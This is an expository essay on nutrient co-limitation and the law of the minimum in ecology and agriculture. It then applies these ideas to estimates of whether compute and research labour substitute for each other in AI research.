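The ratio of the nutrients present may not be a reliable substitute for the experiment, although measuring it would take much less work. In the studies that Harpole and colleagues could check, the ratio of total nitrogen to total phosphorus did not predict which ones were co-limited, possibly because the totals include nutrients in forms that organisms can't use.

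The shortcut worked better in the ocean. Browning and Moore compared the nutrients dissolved in seawater with the amounts that algae typically need. The nutrient that was scarcest relative to those needs limited growth in 73.6% of cases and was co-limiting with one other nutrient in another 15.7%.

Browning and Moore's experiments mostly took place in bottles of seawater. Nitrogen was the primary limiting nutrient in 39% of them and iron in 32%, while nitrogen and iron were co-limiting in 9%. Chlorophyll rose at an average rate of about 3% a day with no nutrients added, 22% with one, 52% with two and 108% with three. Browning and Moore infer that surface waters are often close to co-limitation. Yet average growth would rise with the number of nutrients even if every bottle had a single bottleneck, because a mixture of three is more likely than one nutrient alone to contain the limiting one.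 Mixtures were also more common in experiments on warm water, where algae grow faster, and correcting for temperature weakened the trend. Many of the experiments did not test for co-limitation, and in the Southern Ocean most added only iron.

The grassland trials avoid much of this unevenness, because all 71 sites followed the same protocol for between 4 and 14 years. Fay and colleagues found that nitrogen alone raised plant biomass by 23% on average, phosphorus alone by 6%, and the two together by 43%. The sites fell into four main classes:

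- 21 sites had additive co-limitation, meaning that the gain from both nutrients matched the sum of the separate gains.
- 15 sites had synergistic co-limitation.
- 16 sites responded to a single nutrient, which was nitrogen at 13 of them.
- 15 sites had no limitation by either nutrient.

*Grassland productivity limited by multiple nutrients* (2015), an earlier analysis of 42 of these grasslands, classed 29 as co-limited, but it also counted pairs that included potassium and micronutrients.

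The 21 additive sites are the most awkward for the minimum rule, because additive gains require each nutrient to work alone. They make up almost a third of the sites in the four classes, against the tenth that showed independent co-limitation in Harpole and colleagues' collection. Longer trials and a different way of detecting responses may explain part of the gap. (In the older collection, too, independent co-limitation was more common in longer experiments.)

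Bracken, Hillebrand and colleagues (2015), in *Signatures of nutrient limitation and co-limitation*, looked for evidence of limitation in the concentrations of nutrients inside organisms. If only nitrogen limits a plant, extra nitrogen makes it grow, which dilutes its phosphorus over more tissue, but extra phosphorus should leave the concentration of nitrogen unchanged. If different species in a community are short of different nutrients, adding either one should dilute the other. If the organisms need one nutrient to use another, adding the first might raise the concentration of the second.

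Bracken and colleagues found no general dilution across 118 field and laboratory experiments, except in the sea, where added nitrogen lowered the concentration of phosphorus. Added phosphorus raised the concentration of nitrogen across the experiments as a whole. They read these results as evidence that several nutrients usually limit growth. The lack of dilution counts against single limitation, but also against the version of co-limitation that predicts dilution in both directions. The rise in nitrogen could mean that phosphorus helped organisms take up nitrogen, or that it fed microbes that capture nitrogen from the air.

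### Thresholds and noise

Harpole and colleagues calibrated the 38.5% figure using the 124 studies that reported variation between replicates, which they could test for statistical significance. They chose the percentage that best reproduced the classification from those tests, then applied it to all 641 studies.

This threshold happens to fall between the predictions of two equations in the signature table. Doubling one input raises output by 41% under the multiplicative form, which counts as a response, and by 33% under the additive form, which doesn't. A plot that followed the additive form would therefore not be classified as independently co-limited.

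Between about 25% and 40% of the studies showed strict co-limitation at thresholds from 5% to more than 200%. Lower thresholds greatly increase the share of independent co-limitation, the type that contradicts the minimum rule. They also let in more noise, and negative responses became more common below a threshold of 38.5%, which Harpole and colleagues take as a sign of sampling error.

This choice can change how a trial is classified. *Dominant Species Drive Biomass and Diversity Responses to Nutrient Inputs*, a recent field trial, found that nitrogen raised plant growth by 15%, phosphorus by 6% and both together by 33%. The paper reports synergistic co-limitation, with a p-value of 0.05 for the interaction. Under the 38.5% rule, the same trial would count as no response.

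Small experiments can also misidentify the type of limitation. Suppose a plot is independently co-limited, and the experiment reliably detects the response to both nutrients together but has a 60% chance of detecting each single response. If those chances are independent, the experiment finds both single responses only 36% of the time. It finds just one 48% of the time, which looks like serial or single limitation, and neither 16% of the time, which looks like simultaneous co-limitation. Low power therefore hides evidence against the minimum rule. The opposite error can also occur because both single-nutrient arms share the same control plots. If those plots happen to grow badly, both nutrients will seem to work.

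Interactions are even harder to detect, because the index combines the noise of four averages. Burgess, Jackson and Murrell (2022), in *Are experiment sample sizes adequate to detect biologically important interactions*, studied experiments that use the same four arms to test pairs of environmental stresses. With four replicates per arm, an experiment can detect an interaction only if it is at least about twice the standard deviation between replicates. Burgess and colleagues suspect that most experiments need 20 or more replicates. In one collection of freshwater experiments, fewer than 1% had more than eight.

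If the standard deviation is 20% of the untreated yield, an experiment with four replicates can detect an interaction of about 0.4. It would usually detect the interaction of 1 that the minimum rule predicts when the inputs are in balance, but it would usually miss the interactions of 0.33 and 0.17 that the additive and multiplicative forms predict.

This raises a doubt about the 21 additive grasslands, since a site is also classed as additive when its experiment is too small to detect an interaction. Each site had at least three plots per treatment, or six per combination of nitrogen and phosphorus when the plots with and without potassium are pooled. But averaging over several years removes some of the noise, and Fay and colleagues still detected no interaction when they analysed all 21 sites together (p = 0.48). Low power is therefore unlikely to explain the whole group, although the pooled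 result is weaker evidence because the sites were selected for lacking a detectable interaction.

### Two baselines for synergy

Synergy means a larger joint effect than expected, so finding it depends on the baseline used. The additive baseline adds the two separate gains, as the interaction index does, while the multiplicative baseline multiplies the two response ratios. Under the multiplicative form, a tenfold increase in either input alone gives a response ratio of 3.16, and a tenfold increase in both gives 10. This joint response looks like strong synergy against the additive baseline, which predicts 5.32, but shows no synergy against the multiplicative baseline, which predicts 10.

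Researchers can switch baselines without noticing. Pimentel, Albini and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis‐Driven Research on Multiple Stressors*, note that standard statistical tests use the additive baseline on raw data and the multiplicative one on logarithms. They cite a review of marine studies, about a third of which used logarithms but discussed the results as if the baseline were additive. Harpole and colleagues kept to raw data for this reason. They note that another team used logarithms on some of the same experiments and found smaller-than-expected responses to be the most common kind.

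Fay and colleagues' grassland averages show synergy on both the additive and multiplicative baselines. Adding the separate gains predicts a rise of 29% and multiplying the ratios predicts 30%, but the actual rise was 43%. The most important test of the minimum rule is whether each input has an effect when added alone, and this test needs neither baseline.

### Nutrients that nobody added

A shortage of a third input can hide shortages of two others. Suppose nitrogen and phosphorus are both scarce and there is only 10% more iron than current growth requires. Under the minimum rule, adding nitrogen and phosphorus together would raise growth by at most 10%, and most researchers would record no response. Harpole and colleagues argue that such cases make their count of co-limitation too low.

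These shortages seem to be common in water. In *Anaemic Streams*, Costello, Akinnifesi and colleagues (2026) placed small slow-release nutrient cups in streams across the eastern United States and measured the algae that had grown on them after three to four weeks. In the 40 streams with chlorophyll measurements, nitrogen was limiting or co-limiting in 30, iron in 21, phosphorus in 20 and zinc in 13. Iron alone raised growth in 17 streams, more than phosphorus alone did. An experiment that added only nitrogen and phosphorus would have missed the iron and zinc limitation.

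*Beyond N and P* (Bratt, Kazanski and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 68 fertilisation studies that tested nutrients other than nitrogen and phosphorus, and found that these often mattered as much. In the grasslands that Fay and colleagues studied, however, adding potassium with micronutrients had almost no effect on average. An AI company that varied only its labour and compute could overlook a shortage of data, just as a study that added only nitrogen and phosphorus could overlook a shortage of another nutrient.

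Costello and colleagues used the 38.5% threshold and did not count serial limitation as co-limitation. Even so, independent co-limitation was the most common form of co-limitation in their streams. But each cup had a mixture of algae on it, and the groups differed in which nutrients limited them. Nitrogen limited or co-limited the cyanobacteria in 25 streams but the diatoms in only 14.

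## Allowing for averaging, adaptation and time

Each cup in those streams held a mixture of algae, and a mixture can respond to two nutrients even if every species in it responds to only one. So even a well-run addition experiment can mislead us about what limits the individual organisms. It can also mislead us about the long run, because organisms adapt to shortages and some shortages slowly correct themselves.

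### Averaging over species and fields

Suppose two species of algae, X and Y, grow in separate bays of a lake. Each bay receives 10 units of nitrogen and 10 of phosphorus, and both species follow the law of the minimum. X needs 2 units of nitrogen and 1 of phosphorus for each gram of growth, so nitrogen limits it to 5 grams. Y needs 1 unit of nitrogen and 2 of phosphorus, so phosphorus limits it to 5 grams.

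| Change in both bays | Species X | Species Y | Whole lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 g | 5 g | 10 g |
| Nitrogen doubled | 10 g | 5 g | 15 g |
| Phosphorus doubled | 5 g | 10 g | 15 g |
| Both doubled | 10 g | 10 g | 20 g |

The lake as a whole responds to each nutrient alone, and the gain from adding the nutrients together equals the sum of the separate gains. Fay and colleagues found this additive pattern at 21 of their grassland sites, so each plant there could still have a single bottleneck.

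The elasticity of substitution, σ, also depends on whether it is measured for each species or for their total. If each bay loses 2 units of nitrogen and gains 2 of phosphorus, X shrinks to 4 grams, Y grows to 6, and the total stays at 10. Someone who saw only the totals would conclude that phosphorus replaces nitrogen perfectly, although σ is zero for both species.

Something similar happens in real lakes. *A Review of the Effect of Trace Metals on Freshwater Cyanobacterial Growth* (Facey, Apte and Mitrovic, 2019) reports that extra iron in Lake Tanganyika stimulated cyanobacteria but not diatoms or green algae. *Emergence of nutrient co-limitation through movement in stoichiometric meta-ecosystems* (Marleau, Guichard and Loreau, 2015) describes a lake where groundwater brought in different proportions of nitrogen and phosphorus at different places. Each part of the lake generally had one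 limiting nutrient for algae, but the lake as a whole could count as co-limited.

When species share the same water, their proportions can change. In the example, 5 units of phosphorus go unused in X's bay and 5 units of nitrogen in Y's. If the bays mix, the two species can use each other's leftovers, and the total rises from 10 grams to 13.3. If nitrogen then becomes more plentiful, X increases relative to Y until the two again use up both nutrients. The community returns to a single bottleneck only when one nutrient is more than twice as plentiful as the other, because then no combination of X and Y can use up the more plentiful one.

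Danger, Daufresne and colleagues (2008), in *Does Liebig's law of the minimum scale up from species to communities?*, predicted this kind of adjustment from a model and tested it on bacteria in small laboratory containers. Communities tended to match their chemical composition to the available nutrients, which single species could not do, and so became co-limited over a wide range of nutrient ratios. The result depended on how diverse the community was, which makes sense because a community can adjust only as far as its most extreme members allow.

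However, combining many minimum rules doesn't always give a gentle curve. *Multistability and regime shifts in microbial communities* describes a model in which every species follows the minimum rule, yet the community can jump from one stable state to another.

### From single plants to Cobb–Douglas

Agricultural economists had a similar puzzle. The minimum rule often fits well on small, uniform plots, yet economists who study whole farms usually assume that yields respond smoothly to inputs. In *A von Liebig Model for Water and Nitrogen Crop Response*, Grimm, Paris and Williams found that the rule fit data for wheat, corn and cotton better than smooth curves did, though the comparison was inconclusive for silage and sugar beets.

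Berck and Helfand (1988), in *Reconciling the von Liebig and Differentiable Crop Production Functions*, showed how both could be right. Suppose a farmer spreads fertiliser evenly over a field, but some spots get more water than others. Each plant follows the minimum rule. The gain in the field's average yield from one more unit of fertiliser is then

a × (share of the field with water to spare)

where a is the gain for a plant that has plenty of water. At low doses, almost every plant has water to spare. As the dose rises, more and more plants run short of water and stop responding, so the yield curve bends gradually, even though each plant's own response stops abruptly.

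The shape of the curve depends on how the water varies. If all amounts between two limits are equally common, the curve is quadratic. If the amounts follow a Pareto distribution, with many dry spots and a few very wet ones, it is Cobb–Douglas, a form in which neither input ever becomes the sole bottleneck. Uneven watering lowers the total yield for a given average amount of water, because the dry spots lose more than the wet spots gain.

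The economist Hendrik Houthakker had obtained a similar result for industry in 1955. In his model, as Berck and Helfand summarise it, each firm needs its inputs in fixed proportions, the proportions differ between firms, and a firm produces only if it can avoid a loss. If the proportions follow a Pareto distribution, the industry as a whole has a Cobb–Douglas production function. When labour gets cheaper, for example, firms that need a lot of it can start producing, so the industry uses more labour per machine even though no firm can change its own proportions.

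A good Cobb–Douglas fit to the totals is therefore weak evidence about what happens inside any one firm, plant or research team, though it may still be the right equation for decisions about the whole. Berck and Helfand cite Richard Perrin's comparison of fertiliser recommendations. With precise soil data, the minimum rule gave slightly higher profits than a quadratic curve, but with only average soil data, the quadratic curve did much better. The smooth curve also lasts only as long as the unevenness that produces it. If the farmer fixes the sprinklers so that every plant gets the same amount of water, the abrupt stop returns.

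### Shifting effort towards the scarcest resource

A single plant can also become co-limited by changing which tissue it grows. In 1985 the plant ecologists Arnold Bloom, Stuart Chapin and Harold Mooney compared plants to firms that move their spending to wherever the return is highest. A plant short of nitrogen grows more roots and fewer leaves until a further shift would no longer help.

Suppose a plant has 10 units of tissue. Each unit of root takes up enough nitrogen for 1 gram of growth, and each unit of leaf captures enough light for 4 grams. Growth follows the minimum rule. An even split gives 5 grams of growth and wastes three quarters of the light. With 8 units of root and 2 of leaf, the plant has enough nitrogen and light for 8 grams.

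Now double the nitrogen in the soil. At first nothing happens, because the leaves cannot support more than 8 grams. Doubling the light instead has no effect at first either, so a short experiment would find simultaneous co-limitation. After the plant has rebalanced its roots and leaves, the extra nitrogen alone raises growth to 13.3 grams, and the extra light alone raises it to 8.9. If a unit of root supports n grams of growth and a unit of leaf supports l grams, growth after rebalancing is

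10/(1/n + 1/l)

This is the additive form. The plant's σ is 0 before it can adjust and 0.5 afterwards. Rebalancing ensures that the plant can gain nothing more by moving tissue between roots and leaves. It doesn't make nitrogen and light equally important, since their elasticities before the doubling are 0.8 and 0.2.

Cells can shift their internal resources in a similar way, which is the idea behind the terraced barrel in *Global constraint principle for microbial growth laws*. Tang and Riley point out that models that apply the minimum rule directly to nutrient uptake keep the organism's chemical composition fixed, so these models can't easily represent such shifts.

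### Twelve populations of *E. coli*

Evolution can shift a population's needs further than one organism can adjust within its lifetime. Warsi and Dykhuizen (2017), in *Evolutionary implications of Liebig's law of the minimum*, grew 12 populations of *E. coli* for 34 days, or about 400 generations. They used chemostats, vessels in which fresh nutrients flow in at a constant rate and an equal volume of culture flows out. Four populations had low nitrogen, four had low magnesium, and four had low levels of both.

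Warsi and Dykhuizen first checked what limited the original strain when both magnesium and nitrogen were low. The bacteria reached the same density as when only magnesium was low, and left some nitrogen unused. Genes that become active during nitrogen starvation stayed inactive. Magnesium was therefore the single bottleneck at the start, as the minimum rule predicts.

If only the bottleneck mattered for evolution, the populations short of both nutrients should have evolved in the same way as those short of magnesium, and they partly did.

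| Environment | Gain in fitness over the ancestor | Genes with common mutations |
|---|---|---|
| Low nitrogen | 2.8–4.1% | Two genes that control the response to nitrogen starvation |
| Low magnesium | 1.1–5.0% | A regulator that responds to low magnesium, a gene for building the outer membrane, and a toxin gene |
| Both low | 1.5–3.7% | Two other outer-membrane genes, the same toxin gene, a gene for ending transcription, and one involved in nitrogen metabolism |

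Mutations in the membrane genes make sense because magnesium stabilises the membrane, and a cell that needs less magnesium there has more for other uses. Some of the mutations may have spread by chance alongside useful ones. The nitrogen gene mutated in more than one of the populations short of both nutrients, which suggests that the nitrogen shortage had begun to matter too.

Two further tests support this. Bacteria that had evolved with both nitrogen and magnesium scarce had an average advantage of about 2.6% over their ancestor in that environment. The advantage was about 5% when nitrogen was plentiful and only magnesium was scarce, so low nitrogen was limiting the benefit of their adaptation to low magnesium. Warsi and Dykhuizen also built a strain with two mutations that help when magnesium is scarce. It had a 4% advantage when only magnesium was scarce, but when both nutrients were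 scarce it had a 1% disadvantage and its nitrogen-starvation genes became more active.

By the end of the experiment, one of the four populations short of both nutrients had used up all its nitrogen, while in others the leftover nitrogen rose and fell. The experiment didn't add each nutrient separately to the evolved populations, so it can't show whether they had become co-limited or the bottleneck had moved to nitrogen. Warsi and Dykhuizen conclude that the minimum rule holds in the short term but not over evolutionary time, when they expect selection to favour organisms limited by several nutrients at once. Their results are consistent with both claims but support the short-term one better.

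### Lake 227 and the nitrogen that came from the air

Averaging and adaptation tend to make systems with single bottlenecks look co-limited. Time can have the opposite effect when the system itself replenishes one of the scarce inputs.

Ecologists distinguish the *proximate* limit, which holds growth back now, from the *ultimate* limit, which sets its level once the system has adjusted. Nitrogen and phosphorus in water are the standard example. Some cyanobacteria can fix nitrogen, turning nitrogen gas from the air into a form that living things can use. When usable nitrogen is scarce, they have an advantage over other algae, and the nitrogen they fix eventually becomes available to the rest. Phosphorus has no comparable source in the air. The oceanographer Toby Tyrrell therefore proposed in 1999 that nitrogen is the proximate limit on growth in the ocean and phosphorus the ultimate one.

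The best-known test is Lake 227, a five-hectare lake in northwestern Ontario that researchers have fertilised since 1969. Schindler, Hecky and colleagues report the first 37 years of the experiment in *Eutrophication of lakes cannot be controlled by reducing nitrogen input* (2008). Eutrophication is the overgrowth of algae caused by excess nutrients. The team kept the phosphorus dose roughly constant and cut the nitrogen in two steps.

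| Years | Nitrogen added per year | Phosphorus added per year | Nitrogen-fixing cyanobacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1974 | 308 kg | 25 kg | None detected |
| 1975–1989 | 110 kg | 20–24 kg | Dominant every July and August |
| 1990–2005 | None | 24–32 kg | Abundant in every year but 1996 |

Nitrogen-fixers appeared in large numbers within weeks of the first nitrogen cut. The average mass of algae did not differ significantly between the three periods, so Schindler and colleagues concluded that cutting nitrogen was futile and that managers should cut phosphorus. Higgins, Paterson and colleagues, in *Biological Nitrogen Fixation Prevents the Response of a Eutrophic Lake*, extended the record to 46 years and again concluded that fixation had cancelled out the nitrogen cut.

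Short tests on the same lake suggested the opposite. Schindler (2012), in *The dilemma of controlling cultural eutrophication of lakes*, notes that researchers who tested bottles of its water in midsummer would find extreme nitrogen limitation and recommend cutting nitrogen inputs, although the lake had received no nitrogen fertiliser for 22 years. Early in the experiment, bottle tests had been misleading about carbon too. They showed that algae were short of it, but in the open lake carbon dioxide entered from the air and the algae kept growing until phosphorus ran out. Schindler makes the same objection to a large synthesis of nutrient experiments, in which the average study lasted only seven days.

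Lake 227 is still only one lake, and its algae ranged from about 1,500 milligrams per cubic metre in one year to 39,000 in another. A moderate effect of the nitrogen cuts could be hard to detect in such data. The lowest figure came in 1996, after the team had added pike, which ate all the small fish. Tiny grazing animals then multiplied and ate the algae. The team was adding as much phosphorus as before, so a steady supply of the ultimate limiting nutrient doesn't determine the amount of algae in every year.

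The lake also entered its phosphorus-only years with a stock of nitrogen from two decades of fertiliser and fixation. Total nitrogen in the water then slowly fell from about 1,200 micrograms per litre to 800. Scott and McCarthy (2010), in *Nitrogen fixation may not balance the nitrogen pool in lakes*, reanalysed the record and questioned whether fixation can keep up over the periods that matter to lake managers. Schindler replies that fixation need not supply all the nitrogen that algae use in a year, because much of it returns from the sediment. Nearby Lake 261 had no stock of fertiliser nitrogen, and when researchers added only phosphorus to it, both nitrogen and algae at least doubled over four years.

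### The dispute over controlling nitrogen as well

In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Paerl, Scott and colleagues (2016) argue for cutting both nitrogen and phosphorus in many lakes. They accept that phosphorus cuts have reduced harmful blooms in many places, but say the cuts failed in others. They also cite whole-lake experiments in which the two nutrients together often stimulated blooms more than either alone.

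Schindler had already objected to part of this reasoning in 2012. Some of the whole-lake data that others had cited in support of dual control came from the first few years of fertilisation, before nitrogen had time to build up. The effects of adding nutrients are also a poor guide to the effects of removing them. Sediments can release old phosphorus for years, sometimes delaying full recovery by 10 to 40 years, so managers may give up on a phosphorus cut too early. In a shallow German lake, cutting nitrogen made the sediment release more phosphorus. Schindler lists about 20 lakes and coastal waters that recovered after phosphorus control and says no long-term, whole-lake evidence showed a need to control nitrogen.

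Shatwell and Köhler responded to that challenge with a 37-year record of Lake Müggelsee in Germany, where inputs of both nitrogen and phosphorus fell. The record covers the right timescale, but the simultaneous cuts make it hard to separate the effects of the two nutrients.

Andersen, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Nitrogen fixation may not alleviate stoichiometric imbalances that limit primary production*, ran a replicated experiment instead. They placed 12 plastic tubes, each three metres wide and open to the air and the sediment, in shallow ponds in Mississippi. For three years every tube received the same dose of phosphorus and one of four doses of nitrogen. At the lowest nitrogen dose, fixation supplied about half to three quarters of the nitrogen in the algae, depending on the year. Even so, those tubes had only a quarter to a half as much chlorophyll as the tubes with the highest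 dose, and fixed nitrogen did not build up from one year to the next. Andersen and colleagues think that lakes like these lose more nitrogen than fixation supplies, through burial in the sediment or microbes that turn it back into gas, but they did not measure these losses directly.

This is good evidence that fixation doesn't always catch up within three years, but it has weaknesses. Chlorophyll exaggerates the effect of nitrogen, because algae with plenty of nitrogen contain more chlorophyll for their mass, as Schindler and colleagues found in Lake 227. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since photosynthesis measurements in the first year showed the same pattern. The low-nitrogen tubes also had two to four times as much chlorophyll as the unfertilised ponds around them, a difference that was not statistically significant but may be real. Three years is also short compared with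 the decades of data from Lake 227.

The two sides' results are compatible if lakes differ in how quickly nitrogen fixation makes up a shortage. Lake 227 replaces its water only about every four years and, according to Schindler, loses little nitrogen to the air, so fixed nitrogen can accumulate. In shallow, warm lakes with heavy losses, nitrogen may stay scarce indefinitely. There is strong evidence that cutting phosphorus works, and most of the remaining doubt is about how much cutting nitrogen as well would help, and in which lakes. Cutting nitrogen alone in several shallow lakes for a decade or more would test this much better than more bottle experiments.

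Policy has been moving towards controlling both nitrogen and phosphorus. Facey and colleagues say that phosphorus reduction has been the most common approach since the 1970s and that nitrogen or dual control has spread more recently. The Society for Freshwater Science (SFS, 2018) supports limits on both nutrients because what limits growth varies by place and season within the same river basin. Schindler cites estimates that controlling both nutrients in the Baltic Sea would cost €3.1 billion, compared with €0.21–0.43 billion for phosphorus alone.

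### What to ask of a limitation claim

1. **Over what period?** A test that lasts a week finds the proximate limit. Before applying the result to the next decade, ask whether the system can produce more of the scarce input itself, as a lake can with nitrogen and an AI company may be able to with research labour.
2. **At what level of aggregation?** If half of all AI research teams lacked chips and the other half lacked researchers, the industry would look co-limited although every team had a single bottleneck. More chips would help the industry only if they reached the teams that lacked them.
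3. **With what freedom to adjust?** Find out what stayed fixed during the test, such as the mix of species, the balance of roots and leaves, or a company's split of spending between chips and staff. If these can change later, a σ from the short test is probably too low for the long run.

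## Measuring whether compute and research labour can replace each other

Nobody has published a factorial addition experiment on AI research, so economists have tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution, from what AI companies buy. If chips can easily replace researchers, companies should buy far more chips per researcher when chips become cheaper. If research needs the two in fixed proportions, the number of chips per researcher should stay the same whatever the prices.

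### One data set, two answers

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* by Whitfill and Wu applies this reasoning to OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data consist of 27 firm-years, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu assume that a company's research effort is a CES function of its research compute, K, and its staff, H, and that the company gets its research done at the lowest possible cost. If w is the wage and r is the price of compute, it then chooses its inputs so that

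ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

So σ is the slope of a line, the percentage rise in compute per employee when wages rise by one per cent relative to the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu give each company its own constant, so a company that always uses a lot of compute doesn't distort the slope. They find σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. That would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

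They then redefine the input as the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. They do this because a test on a tiny model may reveal little about a huge one, so useful experiments may have to grow as models do. With this input, the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18 (0.42 when allowing for errors in the data). Their model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value under the law of the minimum.

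An example with invented numbers shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Over several years, compute falls to a tenth of its old price relative to wages, a company's staff grows tenfold, and its research compute per employee grows 400-fold. Compute per employee has risen much more than its price has fallen, so

σ = log 400 / log 10 = 2.6

Now count experiments instead. The company's total research compute has grown 4,000-fold. If its training runs have grown just as much, it can run no more near-frontier experiments than before, which is a tenth as many per employee. Each experiment uses 4,000 times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs 400 times as much relative to wages. The company has cut experiments per employee only tenfold in response to a 400-fold price rise, so

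σ = log 10 / log 400 = 0.4

Either way, the company's spending on research compute has grown 40-fold relative to its wage bill. A company that spends more on something as its price falls is probably using it to replace something else, whereas one that spends more as the price rises probably can't do without it. The two estimates disagree because it is unclear whether the companies were buying computation, which has become cheaper, or informative experiments, which have become more expensive.

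Whitfill and Wu see some reason to doubt the raw-compute version, because adding training compute to the regression changes σ greatly, and it should not if that version were correct. But their data can't support this test. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they estimated it as a third of each company's training compute. Adding training compute therefore puts nearly the same variable on both sides of the equation, which would change the slope even if the raw-compute version were right.

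The division by three also weakens the near-frontier estimate because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, leaving only headcount to determine σ. The estimate could be clearly positive only if companies with the same training compute employed fewer people when wages were high relative to chip prices. They didn't, but fast-growing companies hire for many reasons, so this is weak evidence about whether researchers can replace experiments.

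### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

The one-third ratio comes from a report in The Information, a news site, that OpenAI spent $1 billion on research compute and $3 billion on training compute in 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates the two. The $1 billion was also only part of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI therefore put OpenAI's total research and development compute at $5 billion and estimated that the final training runs of released models made up only about 10% of it. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. OpenAI therefore spent about nine times as much on other research and development compute as on final training runs, by these estimates, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed that it spent a third as much on research as on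 training.

This discrepancy does not by itself bias the estimate of 2.58. The regression uses logarithms, so multiplying every figure for research compute by 27 changes only the constant. Each company has its own constant, so differences between companies don't bias the estimate either, as long as they stay the same over time. Such differences do exist. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share of final runs at 9.6% for OpenAI, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax.

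The estimate of σ is biased if the ratio of research compute to training compute changes over time. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's annual spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion. That happened after Whitfill and Wu's data end, but it shows how quickly the ratio can change. If research compute had tripled relative to training compute with every tenfold fall in the relative price of compute, the true σ would be about 3.1 instead of 2.58. For σ to be below 1, research compute would have had to shrink more than 38-fold relative to training compute with every tenfold price fall, which is hard to believe. The near-frontier estimate is much more vulnerable, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, because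 they hold the number of experiments constant.

| Possible error | Effect on the raw-compute estimate of σ |
|---|---|
| Research compute is a different, but constant, multiple of training compute | None |
| The multiple differs between companies but not over time | None |
| Research compute grew faster than training compute | Too low |
| Researchers became a smaller share of staff | Too low |
| Shares in the company became a larger part of pay | Too high |
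| Random errors in wages or chip prices | Too low |
| Better algorithms made each chip more useful for research | Too high, but the true σ is still above 1 |

The last error arises because better algorithms lower the price of useful computation even when chip prices stay the same. Companies were therefore responding to a larger price fall than the one in the data, so the estimate of σ is too high.

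The less reliable wage data seem to have little effect on Whitfill and Wu's results. The most reliable figures come from the financial statements of DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018). Whitfill and Wu filled in the rest from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports, and assumed that salary was always 40% of total pay. When they used only DeepMind's 11 years, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.30 for raw compute and −0.01 for near-frontier experiments, close to their main results.

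The estimates are more sensitive to chip prices. Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each company used in each year, and they priced them at cloud rental rates. When they calculated compute prices differently, the raw-compute estimate fell to 0.89. When they used only data from 2020 onwards, it was 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. They describe all these results as qualitatively similar, but the line between complements and substitutes is at 1, and neither estimate is clearly on one side of it. The near-frontier estimates range from −0.77 to 0.13 across the checks. These are all below 1, which points to complements, but −0.77 is an impossible value and suggests either a lot of noise or a wrong equation.

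The 27 observations are also less informative than their number suggests. They come from only four companies, and wages, chip prices and training compute all followed strong trends, so anything else that changed steadily over the decade could have produced the slope. For example, researchers may have become better at using large amounts of compute, which would have raised both their pay and the compute each of them used, and so would look like substitution. Whitfill and Wu tried to remove this effect by using only wage differences that came from local labour markets, and got estimates of 2.77 and 0.13.

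A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, described the findings as inconclusive. In October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* still treated strong complementarity between experiments and labour as an open possibility. The estimates are too fragile to settle whether σ is above or below 1, but they show that estimating it requires first deciding how large an experiment must be to be useful.

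### Borrowing an estimate from manufacturing

Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion have often relied on figures from other industries. The economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated that σ between labour and capital in US manufacturing is about 0.7. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) takes a range of 0.5 to 0.7 from their later work, and notes that this range concerns traditional capital, not AI. If σ is 0.7 in AI research, a fixed stock of compute caps the speed of progress, however many AI researchers a company runs.

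Tom Davidson disputes this comparison in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He reports that published estimates of σ for the wider economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, and argues that several factors should make it higher in AI research.

Most of these estimates measure what happens within a year or so of a change. Over longer periods, σ appears to be close to 1. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that companies eventually invent production methods that suit the new mix of inputs. In a factory this takes years or decades, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. That is plausible for software and planning, but less so where the reorganisation itself requires experiments, because a team can't know which small tests predict the results of large training runs until it has done some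 of both.

The industrial studies also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI systems may become smarter and faster as well. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one than if everyone were average. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if a smarter researcher gets twice as much information out of each experiment, output can double even under the minimum rule, because the scarce compute has become more productive. Better AI labour can therefore relieve a shortage of compute without replacing any of it, so this effect isn't, strictly, evidence for a higher σ.

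Davidson's most important argument is that algorithmic progress reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given capability, the same chips can test twice as many ideas on models of that capability. A company that gains AI researchers through better software would therefore also be able to run more experiments, so neither input would stay fixed.

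Sceptics can reply that near-frontier experiments are the ones that matter, and that a company cannot run more of them if the size of frontier training runs grows as fast as its compute. Davidson answers that researchers may be able to learn enough from experiments that use an ever smaller fraction of the company's compute. He also argues that training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips over the past ten years, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen. If these experiments were a hard bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

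The historical argument counts against a σ of zero in the near-frontier version. It is weaker against a σ of 0.5 or 0.7, because the field added researchers over the same decade, and they could have made up for some of the missing experiments. The argument also depends on steady progress, and Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, consider the evidence for a constant rate of software progress quite weak.

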